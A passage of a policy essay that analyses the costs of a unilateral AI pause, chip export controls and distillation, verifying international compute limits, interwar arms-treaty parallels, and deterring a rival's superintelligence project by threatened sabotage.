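A rival that had been copying the leader would take *L* months to catch up with the leader's existing models, and would slow down only then. It would then progress at some fraction *r* of its old pace, so after a pause of *P* months, where *P* is greater than *L*, it would be ahead by *r* × (*P* − *L*) months of progress at its old pace.

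The leader keeps more of its lead if it can stop the copying, or block the rival's access to chips, from the first day of the pause. If that immediately cuts the rival's pace to *r*, the remaining lead is *L* − *rP*. In the table, *L* is seven months and *r* is one half. A minus sign means the country that paused has fallen behind.

| Length of pause | Rival keeps its pace | Rival slows after catching up | Rival slows from the start |
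|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 months | −5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 18 months | −11 | −5.5 | −2 |

China could catch up during a pause even if, as is commonly argued, it depends on copying America. That dependence limits how far ahead China could get, but it doesn't preserve America's lead while there are still American models to copy. If the true lead is only a couple of weeks, almost any useful pause would erase it.

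The country that paused could then try to catch up. If it makes *s* months of progress for every month the rival makes, it closes a gap of *D* months in *D*/(*s* − 1) months. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. At that speed, closing a five-month gap would take five or six months.

That is probably too optimistic. If American companies had been progressing 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead would have grown by almost 11 months a year, and Epoch AI's figures show nothing close to that. Chinese companies must have offset much of the American advantage by copying or by being more efficient. If *s* were only 1.2, recovering the same deficit would take 25 months. But American companies could copy too, which would be easy if Chinese developers kept publishing their models.

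These formulas assume steady speeds, and Brose's warning is strongest when that assumption fails. If China reached rapid AI self-improvement while America was paused, its pace would rise just as the gap opened, and a few months could matter more than several years do now. The disadvantage from a given pause therefore grows as self-improvement gets closer, but so does the value of the safety research that the pause would allow.

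Parrack recommends pacing, a slowdown rather than a pause. Companies would cap the computing power they spend on research and go on selling their products. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. An American company with 3.5 times a rival's chips could match the rival's pace with about 29 per cent of them, keeping its lead the same length, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If the rival was also copying, the company would need a larger share to match its pace.

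Parrack adds that developing AI at full speed also leads to setbacks, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026.

### Chip controls and distillation

American export controls have left China short of advanced chips. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

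Chips still reach China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies have also learned to work with the chips they have. Graylin described a food delivery company that linked 50,000 Huawei chips and trained a model only a few months behind the American ones.

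Distillation lets a developer save on chips by using the results of someone else's research. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in campaigns it blamed on the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Arbel and Tokson cite the case as evidence of how fast knowledge spreads. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. But analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap partly by becoming more efficient.

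Distillation also has limits. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' answers gets few examples of hacking.

In the pause arithmetic, chip controls and limits on distillation both reduce *r*. Together they could put Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Better security would also reduce *r*. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models, and notes that AI companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. A pause would give them time to improve their security, which may be one of the better reasons for a country that fears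 China to slow down.

### Whether progress would surge afterwards

Interwar naval tonnage cannot show whether AI would advance suddenly after a pause, when developers could use all the chips that had accumulated. Current figures give some idea of how large that jump could be.

The computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). If that continued through a two-year pause, developers would finish with about 11 times the computing power they started with. They would have had those chips without a pause too, so the pause would not bring powerful AI any sooner. But developers might then go straight from today's models to ones trained with 11 times as much computing power, without the chance to learn from models in between.

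AI companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models. This would reduce the surge but probably not prevent it, because other customers would keep buying chips that a developer could rent after the pause. Epoch AI reports that the leading AI companies probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Researchers would also accumulate untried methods if the pause covered only large training runs.

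Governments could avoid this by ending a pause in stages. They might let the largest permitted training run double every few months, with safety tests at each stage. This would be easier if the pause were mutual, because a country that had paused alone and fallen behind would want to use everything it had.

The stored chips and methods that make the end of a pause dangerous would also help a country that fell behind by pausing to catch up. A critic who predicts a sudden leap in AI capabilities after a pause therefore has trouble arguing that such a country could never catch up.

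### What inspectors could observe

Premise 5 is that no agreement can bind the rival, largely because nobody could check it. The most practical thing to check is computing power, since training the most capable models takes a great many specialised chips. Verification could proceed in four steps:

1. **Count the chips as they are made.** Almost all AI computing power comes through a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI. Inspectors there could record each chip and its buyer. They would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei.
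2. **Find the data centres.** Large ones need power lines, substations and cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Electricity records would show roughly how hard the chips were working.
3. **Inspect them.** Inspectors could compare the chips on site with the register and examine how the operator had connected them. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI calculates, so a few owners could account for most of it.
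4. **Have the chips report.** A chip, or a sealed device attached to it, could record where it was and what sort of work it was doing. Inspectors could then check for a forbidden training run without reading the company's code or its customers' data.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat all six. But many of the devices either do not exist yet or remain untested against a government trying to fool them.

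Critics of verification often focus on the model instead of the chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* warns that "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor", because AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent from all over the world economy. That claim is right about algorithms and talent but largely wrong about computing power, which comes from fewer places than most weapons do.

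A limit on training also avoids part of Dodge and Hochberg's objection that an inspector cannot tell whether a model is for legal briefs or phishing. The inspector would only need to know whether someone was training a model above the limit, whatever its purpose. Even training is getting harder to detect, because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and from outside these attempts look a lot like ordinary use.

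### What inspectors would miss

The biggest gap in any system that counts chips is that it misses better methods, which let developers train comparable models with less computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Kimi took less than a hundredth of the computing power but scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, against 147 for Grok. The estimate for Grok is speculative, however, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models.

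By a rough estimate, training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 145,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 200 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide from an inspector. Training Kimi K2 Thinking in the same time would take about 1,200 chips and less than two megawatts, a setup that could fit in an ordinary industrial building. These estimates assume that each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

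A limit that is easy to check at first also gets harder to check as training methods improve. If better methods halved the number of chips needed every eight months, a training run that takes 145,000 chips today would take about 18,000 in two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, addressed this problem in a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, about two servers' worth, and would restrict research into more efficient training. Inspectors might find the servers, but they would struggle to enforce the restriction on research.

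But small violations may not matter much. Suppose both countries pause and one secretly keeps using a hundredth of its computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the secret project runs at a tenth of the old speed and gains little more than a month in a year. A country that hid a quarter of its chips would run at half speed and gain six months. Inspectors could miss many small sites and still protect the other country, as long as they found the large ones within a few months. This calculation applies Parrack's estimate well beyond the range it was meant for, and a single brilliant idea could make it wrong.

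Smuggling is a more immediate problem, because a register started now would not include chips that have already disappeared. The 71 per cent figure also makes the inspectors' task look easier than it is, because it covers American companies, whereas Washington would worry most about chips in China.

### Comparison with battleships and German rifles

| | Battleships, 1922–36 | German arms, 1919–27 | AI training |
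|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | None | An Allied commission on German soil | None yet |
| Easiest thing to count | Hulls | Guns and factories | Advanced chips and large data centres |
| What escaped notice | True weights | Some hidden weapons | Better methods, small sites, smuggled chips |
| Time needed to break out | Years | Years | Weeks or months, if the chips are in place |

Manufacturing is easier to check for AI than it was in either interwar case. Every naval power built ships in its own yards, while China and the United States both depend on a chip foundry that neither governs. Chips could also have built-in monitoring that runs continuously, which battleships lacked.

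Once the chips are installed, limits on AI are harder to check than interwar limits on warships. A government could not quickly turn a merchant ship into a battleship, and building a new one took years, which gave rivals warning. A company can switch a data centre from serving customers to training a new model by changing the software.

The comparison with Germany fits best when work is done abroad. A developer could rent computing power in a country outside the agreement, much as the German army ran secret schools in the Soviet Union. Those schools produced knowledge rather than weapons, and counting chips would not reveal what a developer had learned.

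### What 128 treaties suggest

Governments often sign arms agreements without any means of checking them. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. They distinguished four levels of oversight:

- An independent body has the right to check compliance.
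- States report on themselves and nobody checks.
- States can raise concerns with one another, but no procedure is binding.
- The agreement provides for no oversight at all.

The largest group of agreements, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, one of only two such agreements from the 2010s, expired in February 2026, leaving no formal system to monitor the American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

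The study, which came out of a two-day research event, counts what treaties provide for and does not measure whether states complied. The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, yet its battleship limits held for almost 15 years, while Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles even with inspectors in the country. A lack of oversight is therefore weak evidence that an agreement will fail.

In the 2000s, states had the technology to verify agreements but stopped making them, which suggests that politics was the obstacle. Wan and colleagues think the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries stood to lose everything if cheating went undetected and had no other way to detect it. The United States and China could be in that position if both came to believe that a secret AI project might endanger them.

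Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states go ahead without the great powers, as they did with the ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed. This might help establish rules for autonomous weapons, but it would not work for a pause. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions ban, and a pause without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would not stop AI development.

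### Deterring a dangerous lead by threatening sabotage

If states cannot agree to halt work on superintelligence, they might threaten to stop one another from building it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both of whom had warned against letting China get ahead. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

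A state that saw a rival seeking AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Since every state could expect this, none would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are so vulnerable. It recommends that governments make the threat more stable by setting out the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities.

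The proposal poses a problem for people who want America to win the race outright. If China can sabotage American projects, speeding them up does not secure America's lead and may provoke an attack. The proposal also gives both sides a reason to accept inspections, which would reassure a rival that might otherwise strike.

However, threatening sabotage requires much of the same information as verifying an agreement. A state would have to know that its rival was close to a decisive lead, and that lead may depend on a new method that satellites cannot detect. The state might wait too long for proof, or attack a harmless project on suspicion. Fear of sabotage would also encourage developers to scatter and hide their computers, making inspection harder.

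The damage from an attack on a data centre might not last. Nuclear deterrence works because a state cannot recover from a nuclear war in any useful time. But a company whose data centre burned down could still have copies of its models and methods elsewhere, and its researchers could start again, so the attacker would have to keep attacking.

That makes escalation the most serious objection. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state that expects its rival to gain a superweapon might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. A covert attack on a training run probably would not start a war between the United States and China, but bombing a data centre in either country might. Each country would have to believe that the other would take that risk, even though the Allies never sent an army back to stop a far weaker Germany from rearming.
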